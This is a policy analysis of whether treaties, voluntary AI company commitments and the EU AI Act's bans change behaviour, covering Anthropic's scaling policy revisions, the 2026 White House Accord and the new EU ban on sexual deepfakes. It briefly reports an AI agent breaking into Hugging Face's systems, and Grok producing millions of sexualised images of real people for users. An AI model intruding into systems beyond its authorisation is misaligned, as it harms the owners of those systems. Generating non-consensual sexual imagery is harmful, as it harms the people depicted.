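Five of the Mine Ban Treaty's 166 members, or 3 percent, have withdrawn. Lebanon recently joined in the middle of a conflict, which brought membership to 162. The low withdrawal rate makes the ban look durable, but most of the 161 members that stayed had no pressing reason to want mines. Of the six NATO members that border Russia, only Norway stayed.

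The treaty has also influenced countries that never joined it. Abramson notes that for decades the United States made no new anti-personnel mines and, apart from one incident in Afghanistan in 2002, did not use them. This restraint has weakened too. President Biden supplied mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted geographical limits on their use by American forces.

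### Which features go with compliance?

| Treaty | Precision | Inspection | Substitutes | Military value | Known breaches | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons (1972) | Broad ban by purpose, no lists | None | Other weapons | Doubtful, because germs are slow and hard to control | Secret Soviet programme | 189 members, still negotiating over verification |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Named chemicals | National reports, with independent measurements of the air | Good and often profitable | Very little | CFC-11 production in China | Universal membership, most production over |
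| Chemical weapons (1993) | Broad ban by purpose, with lists for inspection | Declarations and regular visits | Other weapons | Limited against troops with protective gear | Attacks in Syria, Novichok poisonings | Declared stocks destroyed, undeclared ones still a concern |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | One effect of one kind of weapon | None | Dazzling lasers and ordinary weapons | Low | None well documented among members | In force, hardly tested |
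| Landmines (1997) | One kind of weapon, defined by how it explodes | Self-reporting and outside researchers | Vehicle mines and other defences, though several armies find them insufficient | High for a country that fears invasion, though disputed | Use and production by Ukraine | 162 members after five withdrawals |

The clearest pattern across the five treaties is that states comply more when they have less to give up. States have kept the ban on blinding lasers without inspections, and the Montreal Protocol succeeded once industry had other chemicals to sell. Compliance is not linked to precise definitions in the same way. The landmine treaty has one of the clearest definitions of the five, but it is the only one that members have recently left for military reasons.

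Inspection seems to have more effect on how soon other states learn of a breach and what they can prove than on whether a determined government commits one. Outsiders traced the CFC-11 emissions within a few years and could document the attacks in Syria, while the Soviet Union hid most of its biological programme for well over a decade. Differences in monitoring also distort the table, because a treaty with good monitoring will have more known breaches than one with none, even if its members behave better.

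Five famous treaties are too few to show what caused these outcomes, because they differ in more ways than there are cases. The many forgotten treaties might show a different pattern. Causation may also run in the opposite direction, since governments are more willing to admit inspectors once they have decided they no longer want the weapon.

A fairer test is to compare the same governments' decisions on two treaties. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty but stayed in the chemical weapons treaty, while facing the same Russian threat. That fits the view that military value matters most. But Russia belongs to the chemical weapons treaty and never joined the landmine treaty, so the five may have been unwilling to stay bound by a ban that their most likely enemy had never accepted.

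## Have AI ethics codes and company promises changed behaviour?

Treaties like these take years to negotiate, and AI companies have meanwhile worked mainly under ethics codes and promises of their own. Researchers have tested whether these change behaviour by running an experiment on software developers and by comparing what companies promised with what they later published.

### Does reading a code change decisions?

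The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and updated it in 2018. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether reading the code affects developers' decisions. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience to imagine starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text.

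Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, such as whether to write software that cheats a test, as Volkswagen's engineers had done with diesel emissions. For each one, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The two groups' answers did not differ by a statistically significant amount on any dilemma, among either students or professionals. Excluding the students who had barely looked at the code did not change the result.

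The comparison group had also read that ethics mattered, so the experiment measured only what the code added to a general appeal to behave well. Some dilemmas left little room for improvement. When asked whether to copy a company's data to a personal drive or stay late at the office, 27 of 29 students with the code and 32 of 34 without it chose to stay. The groups were also so small that the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Of eight earlier studies in other fields that McNamara and colleagues cite, six found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code.

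None of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal said they would write the cheating software, and the students who did not mention it were more willing. Students who follow the news may be more careful people, or a known case with a $30 billion bill may influence developers more than a statement of values. The experiment doesn't show what happens when an employer dismisses people for breaking a code, because the participants had nothing to lose.

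### Scoring the promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test powerful new models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft, and report publicly what their models can and cannot do.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the exact wording of the commitments, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent.

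The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17 percent. Wang and colleagues checked whether each company had described its protections for weights, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to staff who needed it. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its commitment, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence that it had. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some of the companies that scored zero mostly do not develop models, and Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off date. The scores could also be too high, because the researchers accepted the companies' own statements.

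Even a perfect score would not show that the promise changed a company's behaviour. OpenAI, for example, might have tested its models anyway. Wang and colleagues had no measure of what the companies did before signing, or of what similar companies did without signing. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show what they have changed because of it.

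Wang and colleagues blame vague wording and the lack of monitoring. The wording is vague enough that nobody can say what would count as failing to "empower" a safety team. But vague promises are also easier to satisfy, because almost any company can point to something it has done for privacy or children. The promise with the lowest score was one of the more concrete ones. Secrecy may explain much of that low score, but the result gives little support to the idea that companies would have kept their promises if the White House had written them more clearly.

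### What followed the Seoul summit

The 16 developers that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk. By March 2026 twelve companies had safety frameworks of roughly this kind, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. The commitments did not prompt all twelve, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had started theirs before the summit or were already following one another's example. Still, anyone can check whether a company has kept a promise to publish a framework, and many companies have published one.

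It is harder to tell whether the frameworks restrain anyone. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) points out that each company defines its own thresholds. Meta's framework reserved its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, while other companies might act on partial signs of danger. One company could therefore halt a model that another would sell. The companies also judge their own compliance. At Google DeepMind, for example, an internal council reviews how the company applies its framework.

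In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the most capable models available, without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and test results. Google had clearly promised to publish this information, but the promise set no deadline, and the card appeared some weeks later. Outsiders noticed the omission straight away, but no authority could penalise Google for it.

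### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a much more demanding promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. If a model reached a defined level of ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to apply stricter safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if those safeguards are not ready. The promise was voluntary but closer to a conditional capability ban than to a general principle.

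Anthropic's promise had an exception from the start. The first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, a second version widened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. This made the promise much weaker 16 months before Anthropic removed it.

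Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) said that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place. It cited a RAND report that calls the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

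Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also cited competition, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic thought the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

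The new policy separates the steps Anthropic will take regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons are in the first group. Security strong enough to prevent state-backed theft of model weights is now only a recommendation for the industry. According to Slashdot's summary of a TIME report, Anthropic will delay development only if it believes that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

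Anthropic also removed a threshold for AI that does AI research. Previously, if a model could replace an entry-level researcher, the company had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The first threshold is now a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one, and reaching it does not create that obligation. In return, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as non-binding. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

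Williams and Freund were critical at first. Breaking a promise to pause would have damaged Anthropic's reputation, and keeping it would have given governments a credible warning. They doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending a model's release would cause the same alarm. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding similar reports. Anthropic still sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact, and it needs outside review only in narrow circumstances. They add that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should press harder for regulation.

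They nevertheless came to see the change more favourably, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better for a company to admit its limits than to make a promise it will not keep. This is a fair defence of Anthropic's candour, but it also implies that the old promise would probably have failed when it was needed.

Nine months later Anthropic did slow down. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company would use the six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and better protect its model weights. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier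 model to address security* that Amodei said he might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

Amodei described the delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger, so it did not revive the old rule. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the delay came amid growing criticism of Anthropic from AI safety researchers, and that the company's shares rose on the news. The rise is some evidence that a company can afford to slow down alone, but six weeks is a short time and Amodei called the delays costly. A company can also end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, still considers the standard that Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate".

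### Vague wording or missing penalties?

Anthropic kept the safeguards it had defined in detail and already paid for. It dropped or downgraded those that were mostly undefined and would have been very expensive. Because the vaguest promises were also the most expensive, either vagueness or expense could explain this pattern.

Two cases help to separate the effect of vague wording from the effect of having no penalty. Anthropic promised to protect its model weights against state-backed thieves. It had not specified every measure, but the aim was definite, and the company downgraded the promise because of the cost of meeting it alone. Google's missing model card is a similar case. Both promises were clear enough to understand, and neither company faced a penalty for breaking them.

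The thresholds in Anthropic's policy were too vague for anyone to say with confidence whether a model had become dangerous enough to require a pause, so nobody could accuse the company of failing to pause. A court would have faced the same difficulty if the policy had been law.

The lack of sanctions looks like the main reason Anthropic could abandon its promise, while vagueness better explains why outsiders could not tell whether the company was keeping it. Even if the tests had been perfectly clear, Anthropic could have rewritten its voluntary policy the day before it had to stop. Scientists in the stem-cell society were likewise able to rewrite their own guidelines on embryos. If a vague duty to pause had instead bound every developer, lawyers would have argued about the biology tests, but Anthropic could no longer have said that its competitors were free to carry on.

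### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord's four layers: internal controls on models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

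President Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. He then set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. When he announced it in October, the government had released nothing that gave it a role in enforcing the Accord, as El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

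The Accord originally had no deadlines. The task force and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The last column of the table shows what each deadline leaves undecided.

| Deadline | Commitment | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
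| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must end |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How long the timeline may be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | What the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a committee of independent directors to meet and check that the company is keeping to the Accord | What happens if the committee does not meet |

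None of these dates had arrived by 6 December 2026, so nobody could have missed one yet. The first commitment will require little of companies that already have safety teams. The last is weaker than it looks, because the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* commits the companies only to "aim" for a meeting.

The auditor is the most substantial item in the Accord, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the Accord does not define who may carry out an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could comply, one with a rigorous examination and the other with a narrow review by a firm that helped design the controls. The gap Desai describes is real, though she runs a company that sells such audits and would profit from stricter requirements.

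The deadlines should at least allow a better test of whether precise wording helps without a penalty. The same six companies have made voluntary promises, some of which anyone can verify, such as hiring an auditor by a fixed date, and some of which nobody can measure, such as having minimum standards. If the companies keep the first kind and neglect the second, that would be evidence that precision helps. However, hiring an auditor is also easier than improving a model's safety, so a fair comparison would have to account for the difference in difficulty.

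Another voluntary scheme is even harder for outsiders to check. In August 2026 the White House announced that it had completed a framework for evaluating advanced models, but would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

### The case for soft law

Companies and officials can agree on a voluntary text quickly. The six signatories of the Accord settled on dates within ten weeks, while proposals for binding federal rules were still before Congress. A company can also correct its own policy as soon as it learns that a test does not work, without waiting for a legislature. But Anthropic's revisions show that a company can use the same freedom to remove commitments that have become inconvenient.

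There is some evidence that voluntary promises change behaviour. Anthropic says its safety policy pushed it to build better classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, because it had promised strong protection against chemical and biological weapons for more capable models. It activated these safeguards in May 2025 and has kept them in place. This is the company's own account, and it had commercial and legal reasons to prevent such misuse anyway. But the promise was specific, it applied to a model Anthropic wanted to release, and the company was able to keep it.

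Voluntary policies can also serve as drafts for legislation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required developers to write them, though California and the EU did so in different ways. When a legislature gives legal force to a practice that companies have already tried, the rule is easier to draft and less likely to prove unworkable.

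### California makes companies follow their own frameworks

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

Companies still decide most of what they promise. SB 53 requires a company that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons, but does not forbid it to lower its standards. The law was already in force when Anthropic abandoned its commitment to pause. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory obligations. A company can therefore keep its more ambitious promises in a document that it does not offer as its legal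 framework.

Making promises legally enforceable may even discourage ambitious ones. A developer risks a penalty if it writes "we will pause" and then does not, so it is much safer writing "we will consider our options". The maximum fine is also tiny for the largest companies. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion in late November 2026, and even a certain $1 million fine for ignoring its framework would cost it far less than delaying a major model. SB 53 will probably do more to expose weakened promises than to prevent them.

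### The EU ties a voluntary code to a binding duty

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, with additional safety duties for the most capable models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes in more detail how to fulfil these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that does not sign has to show this in some other way.

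Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act. This arrangement resembles Braithwaite's scheme for tax law, in which broad binding principles stand above detailed rules. A developer that withdraws from the Code or rewrites its own policy still has the same duties under the Act, which closes a loophole that SB 53 leaves open.

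The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not penalise anyone for breaching them until 2 August 2026. It can now investigate developers, order them to correct problems, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, several hundred times the maximum for a single violation in California. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can also evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine companies for refusing to provide information.

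These powers will matter only if the Commission uses them. Days before they took effect, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An association of small European technology companies complained that Europe had said nothing in response. The Commission's AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, and the Commission had asked for 38 more. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years, and urged the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, which are mostly American. When the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences.

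## How have the European Union's bans on AI practices worked so far?

The EU's AI Act reserves its highest fines for the practices that Article 5 forbids. The first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. A ninth, on systems that make sexual deepfakes or images of child abuse, has applied since 2 December 2026. The Act also imposes broad duties, including those on general-purpose models. The same legislature wrote the bans and the duties and revised them together in 2026, so comparing them is fairer than comparing a statute with an ethics charter.

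### The first eight bans

The table follows the list in the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, and adds the main limit on each ban.

| Forbidden practice | Main limit on the ban |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | Applies only if it distorts their behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | Applies under the same condition |
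| Social scoring | Applies only if the score leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or has nothing to do with the original behaviour |
| Predicting whether someone will commit a crime | Applies only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Collecting faces from the internet or security cameras for a recognition database | Applies only to untargeted collection |
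| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Does not cover medical or safety uses |
| Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation | Does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Has three exceptions, each with strict conditions |

These bans restrict what AI is sold or used for, rather than the capabilities themselves. A company may build software that reads emotions from faces and sell it to a film studio for test screenings, but not to an employer for monitoring staff. The bans also vary in precision, and those on manipulation and social scoring are closer to general standards than to precise rules. An inspector can fairly easily establish whether a school uses emotion-reading software, but would have to argue that a shopping app manipulated its customers enough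 to cause significant harm.

For the first six months, companies could not be fined under the Act for breaking the bans. Penalties became available on 2 August 2025, according to BAUER GROUP's *Sanctions Regime*. The maximum fine for a banned practice is now €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches it is €15 million or 3 percent, and INNOQ's *Article 99* gives a third tier of €7.5 million or 1 percent for supplying false information. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.4 billion for a banned practice, more than twice its maximum for most other breaches. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum in each tier is the lower of the two figures.

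### Live face recognition by the police

The text reproduced in *Article 5 prohibited AI practices* allows police to use AI to identify people in public places in real time only where this is strictly necessary for one of three aims. The first is searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life. The third is finding suspects in crimes on a fixed list, such as murder and armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

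Even then, the police need a national law that permits the technology, and a government doesn't have to propose one. They must assess the effect on people's rights and register the system in an EU database. According to Modulos, which sells compliance software, they also need prior approval from a judge or an independent body. In an emergency they can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours, but if it is refused they must stop and delete the results.

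If someone abducted a child at a railway station, police in a country with the necessary law could scan the station's cameras for the child and the suspected kidnapper. They could not leave the system running afterwards to catch pickpockets, because theft is not on the list of crimes for which the EU allows such scanning.

The ban applies only to live identification by law enforcement, so companies may still make and sell the equipment. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, traces Article 5's police provisions, including this ban, to the EU's powers over data protection, and most of the article's other provisions to its powers over the internal market. Ireland and Denmark have opt-outs that limit how far rules based on the data protection powers bind their police. Police in any country who run recorded footage through the same software come under the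 Act's duties for high-risk systems, which do not apply yet.

The difference between live and recorded images mattered in Hungary. In March 2025, about six weeks after the ban took effect, the Hungarian parliament outlawed assemblies that break its restrictions on showing homosexuality to children, a change aimed at the Budapest Pride march. Participants risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and the police could use face recognition to identify them.

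If Hungary's facial recognition system works in real time, the AI Act forbids using it against marchers, because joining a banned march is a petty offence and not one of the serious crimes for which the Act allows such use. A defender of the Hungarian law could reply that police send still pictures to a forensic institute, which compares them with a database afterwards. Civil-liberties groups pointed out that the Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes, and argued that Hungary's system was fast enough to be covered by the ban.

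A very large crowd joined the march on 28 June 2025 despite a police ban, and the police later announced that they would not penalise participants. That decision removed the most obvious route to a court ruling on how much delay puts a system outside the EU's ban.

A ruling against the police might not have led to a fine either. The Act's penalties took effect five weeks after the march, and each member state decides whether and how much its regulators can fine its public bodies, so a government that wants its police to ignore the ban can also shield them from fines. The Commission can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice, but such cases usually last far longer than the few months between the Hungarian law and the march.

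### How Grok led to a new ban

In late December 2025 the social network X gave its chatbot, Grok, the ability to edit photographs. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* describes how users had it produce sexualised pictures of real women and girls and shared them on X. The Record's *European Council includes nudification ban AI Act* puts the number of images in the millions. The images included fake pictures of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarises reporting by Politico.

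None of the eight bans mentioned sexual images, although apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to control risks on their services. X also faced investigations under data protection law. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that there seemed to be a gap in the law on deepfakes. Another member of the Parliament, Sergey Lagodinsky, wanted to "tackle the technology behind it" rather than reprimand platforms, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

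Legislators could act quickly because they already had a suitable bill. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI to simplify the AI Act and postpone parts of it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the proposal contained no ban on deepfakes, and that the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each added one in March 2026. Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026) reports that the Council gave its final approval on 29 June, and the amendments became law on 27 July.

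The new ban began to apply about eleven months after the scandal began. That is fast for EU legislation, and much faster than the members of the chemical weapons treaty added Novichoks to its schedules. The speed was partly luck, because if the scandal had come a year later, legislators might have had to wait for the Commission to propose another bill.

### What the new ban covers

The ban has two parts. The first covers AI systems that create or alter realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The second covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. The Commission counts both parts as one prohibition, the ninth.

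A system's ability to make such material is not enough to break the law. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the legislators' explanation, according to which the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability. A provider, meaning the company that puts a system on the market, breaks the law in either of two cases. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the wording:

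- Making the material is the system's intended purpose.
- The system makes it "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent this and correct any misuse that people report.

The second case has two conditions, and a provider breaks the law only if both hold. Applied to three products, the test gives these results:

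| Product | Intended for such images? | Foreseeable and reproducible? | Adequate safeguards? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App sold for undressing people in photographs | Yes | Yes | Hardly any | Illegal |
| General image model with strong filters | No | Perhaps, for a determined user | Yes | Legal |
| General image model with weak filters | No | Yes | No | Illegal |

The app is the easiest case, because its advertising shows what it is for. Its provider could avoid the ban only by making sure that the person in the photograph had consented. Under the recitals, a product of this kind should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent, and a box that the user ticks would hardly qualify. The exception for consent covers adults who want such pictures of themselves and medical software that shows a patient's body.

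The deepfake ban restricts behaviour rather than capability, since the model with strong filters can comply even though it may be just as capable of drawing a naked body as the app. Its provider complies by training it to refuse, checking pictures before users see them, and fixing weaknesses as they are found. The provider is not automatically in breach if a user gets round the filters.

The provider of the model with weak filters would probably point to terms of use that forbid such pictures. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), an analysis by an Irish law firm, doubts that contractual terms alone would be adequate, since the recitals mention usage restrictions as only one of several measures. Grok seems to have been this kind of model in late December 2025. It was a general chatbot, and ordinary users could repeatedly get sexualised pictures without modifying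 anything. The EU ban therefore covers general models more clearly than Britain's offence on tools for making abuse images does.

### A broad standard inside a narrow ban

The ban defines the forbidden material precisely, down to a list of body parts in the recitals. But a general image model's compliance depends on whether its safeguards are "reasonable and adequate", a standard almost as open to interpretation as the duty of reasonable care in negligence law.

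The law sets no acceptable failure rate for safeguards against generating nude pictures of real people. If a model complied with 400 of 1,000 test requests for such pictures, its safeguards would clearly be inadequate. If it complied with only two, the provider would have a good defence, but at that rate a service receiving 100,000 such requests a day would still produce 200 pictures daily. Under the binding text, safeguards must "reliably prevent" the material, while under the recitals, measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood would be enough. Courts use recitals to interpret a law but are not bound by them, so a provider that relied on the softer wording would be taking a risk.

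Models that anyone can download are harder to judge. A provider can hardly call it a significant technical modification when a user switches off the filter by deleting one line of code, but it probably can if the user has to retrain the model on thousands of photographs, and many cases fall in between. According to the recitals, what a provider can reasonably do about misuse depends partly on how it released the system. A developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

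The open wording should help the ban last. The recitals link adequate safeguards to the state of the art, so a filter that meets the legal standard in 2026 may fall short in 2028 without any amendment. The wording also leaves providers uncertain about what the law requires, at least until courts or regulators have decided some cases. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and will accept comments until 8 January 2027, so providers have to comply before they have final guidance.

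The precise half of the ban has a different drawback. The recitals exclude realistic pictures of partial nudity that show no intimate parts or sexual activity, so the fake pictures of Busch in a bikini would probably fall outside the ban, although they were part of the scandal that led to it. Other laws may still forbid them. A broader ban on sexually degrading pictures could have covered them, but legislators would have found it harder to reconcile with freedom of expression. They defended the final text partly as "closely tailored".

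The ban is narrower for users than for providers. A business that uses an AI system breaks it only if it intends to make the forbidden material. William Fry adds that the Act exempts private individuals from the duties of users, so national criminal law still mainly governs cases such as a teenager who uses AI to undress a classmate in a picture.

### What have authorities done?

By 5 December 2026, no authority had publicly announced an investigation or a fine under Article 5. The new ban had then applied for three days, but the first eight had applied for 22 months, and fines had been available for the last 16 of those months. AI Law Wiki's *News EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, written before August 2026, also found no formal enforcement action over a prohibited practice.

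On the first day of the deepfake ban, the European Commission acted under a different law, the Digital Services Act. It asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of undressing apps, according to its announcement *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* (2026). Such a request can lead to an investigation and a fine, but it does not mean that a company has broken the law, as tv3.lt's *ES uždraudė DI sistemas, kurios be žmonių sutikimo kuria seksualizuotas klastotes* points out.

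Going to the app stores and search engines first makes sense because an authority may struggle to collect a fine from an anonymous website outside Europe, even though the AI Act applies to providers wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Google and Apple have offices in the EU and can remove an app from millions of phones. Bruna Martins dos Santos of Witness, a human rights organisation, wants authorities to watch payment services as well, according to UA.News.

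No public count exists of the conduct that the first eight bans forbid, so the lack of cases does not show that companies obey them. UA.News reports one small count for the deepfake ban, by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, which found nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU still accessible on the day the ban took effect. One day is too short to judge a law, but providers had known the date for months, so most of them evidently did not expect immediate consequences. Repeating the check after six months would give much better evidence.

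Many EU countries were not ready to enforce the AI Act, for reasons unrelated to how its bans are worded. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* reported in mid-2026 that only eight of the 27 member states had designated a market surveillance authority, the body that polices AI products. A regulator in Luxembourg said it could not enforce the Act until the national parliament had passed a law. By December, Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no regulator, and eleven other countries had only temporary ones.

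An authority may also prefer to use an older law it has experience with when that law covers the same conduct. European data protection regulators had already fined the American company Clearview AI tens of millions of euros for collecting images of faces from the internet before the AI Act banned the practice. The investigations of X in January 2026 had to rely on older laws because Article 5 did not yet cover sexual deepfakes.

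The fines may also do little to deter the companies that the deepfake ban fits best. An undressing site is likely to be a small business, and small businesses face the lower of the two maximum fines. For a site with an annual turnover of €2 million, that is 7 percent of turnover, or €140,000, which could be much less than a year's profit. Authorities can also order a product off the market, which would be the more serious penalty for a site of this size. The fine itself could be enormous for X or Google. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted by Entrevue, expects the ban to at least make large companies think harder about safeguards.

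Individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves. The Commission has opened an online complaint tool for systems that its AI Office supervises. The AI Office handles some of the most prominent cases, including those involving systems built into very large platforms, while national authorities are responsible for most independent apps.

### Which provisions survived the 2026 amendments?

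The amendments of July 2026 treated different parts of the AI Act very differently.

| Provision | Wording | Original start | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | Mostly narrow | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Staff training in AI | Broad | February 2025 | Weakened |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Broad | August 2025 | Still in force |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Fairly narrow | August 2026 | Four extra months for existing systems |
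| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Listed uses, mostly broad duties | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as machinery | Listed products, mostly broad duties | August 2027 | Postponed to August 2028 |
| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | Narrow, with a broad safeguards test | None | Added, from December 2026 |

Legislators kept every ban and added to the list, but postponed duties that require companies to manage risks, use suitable data and keep humans in control. This appears to support the view that narrow bans last longer.

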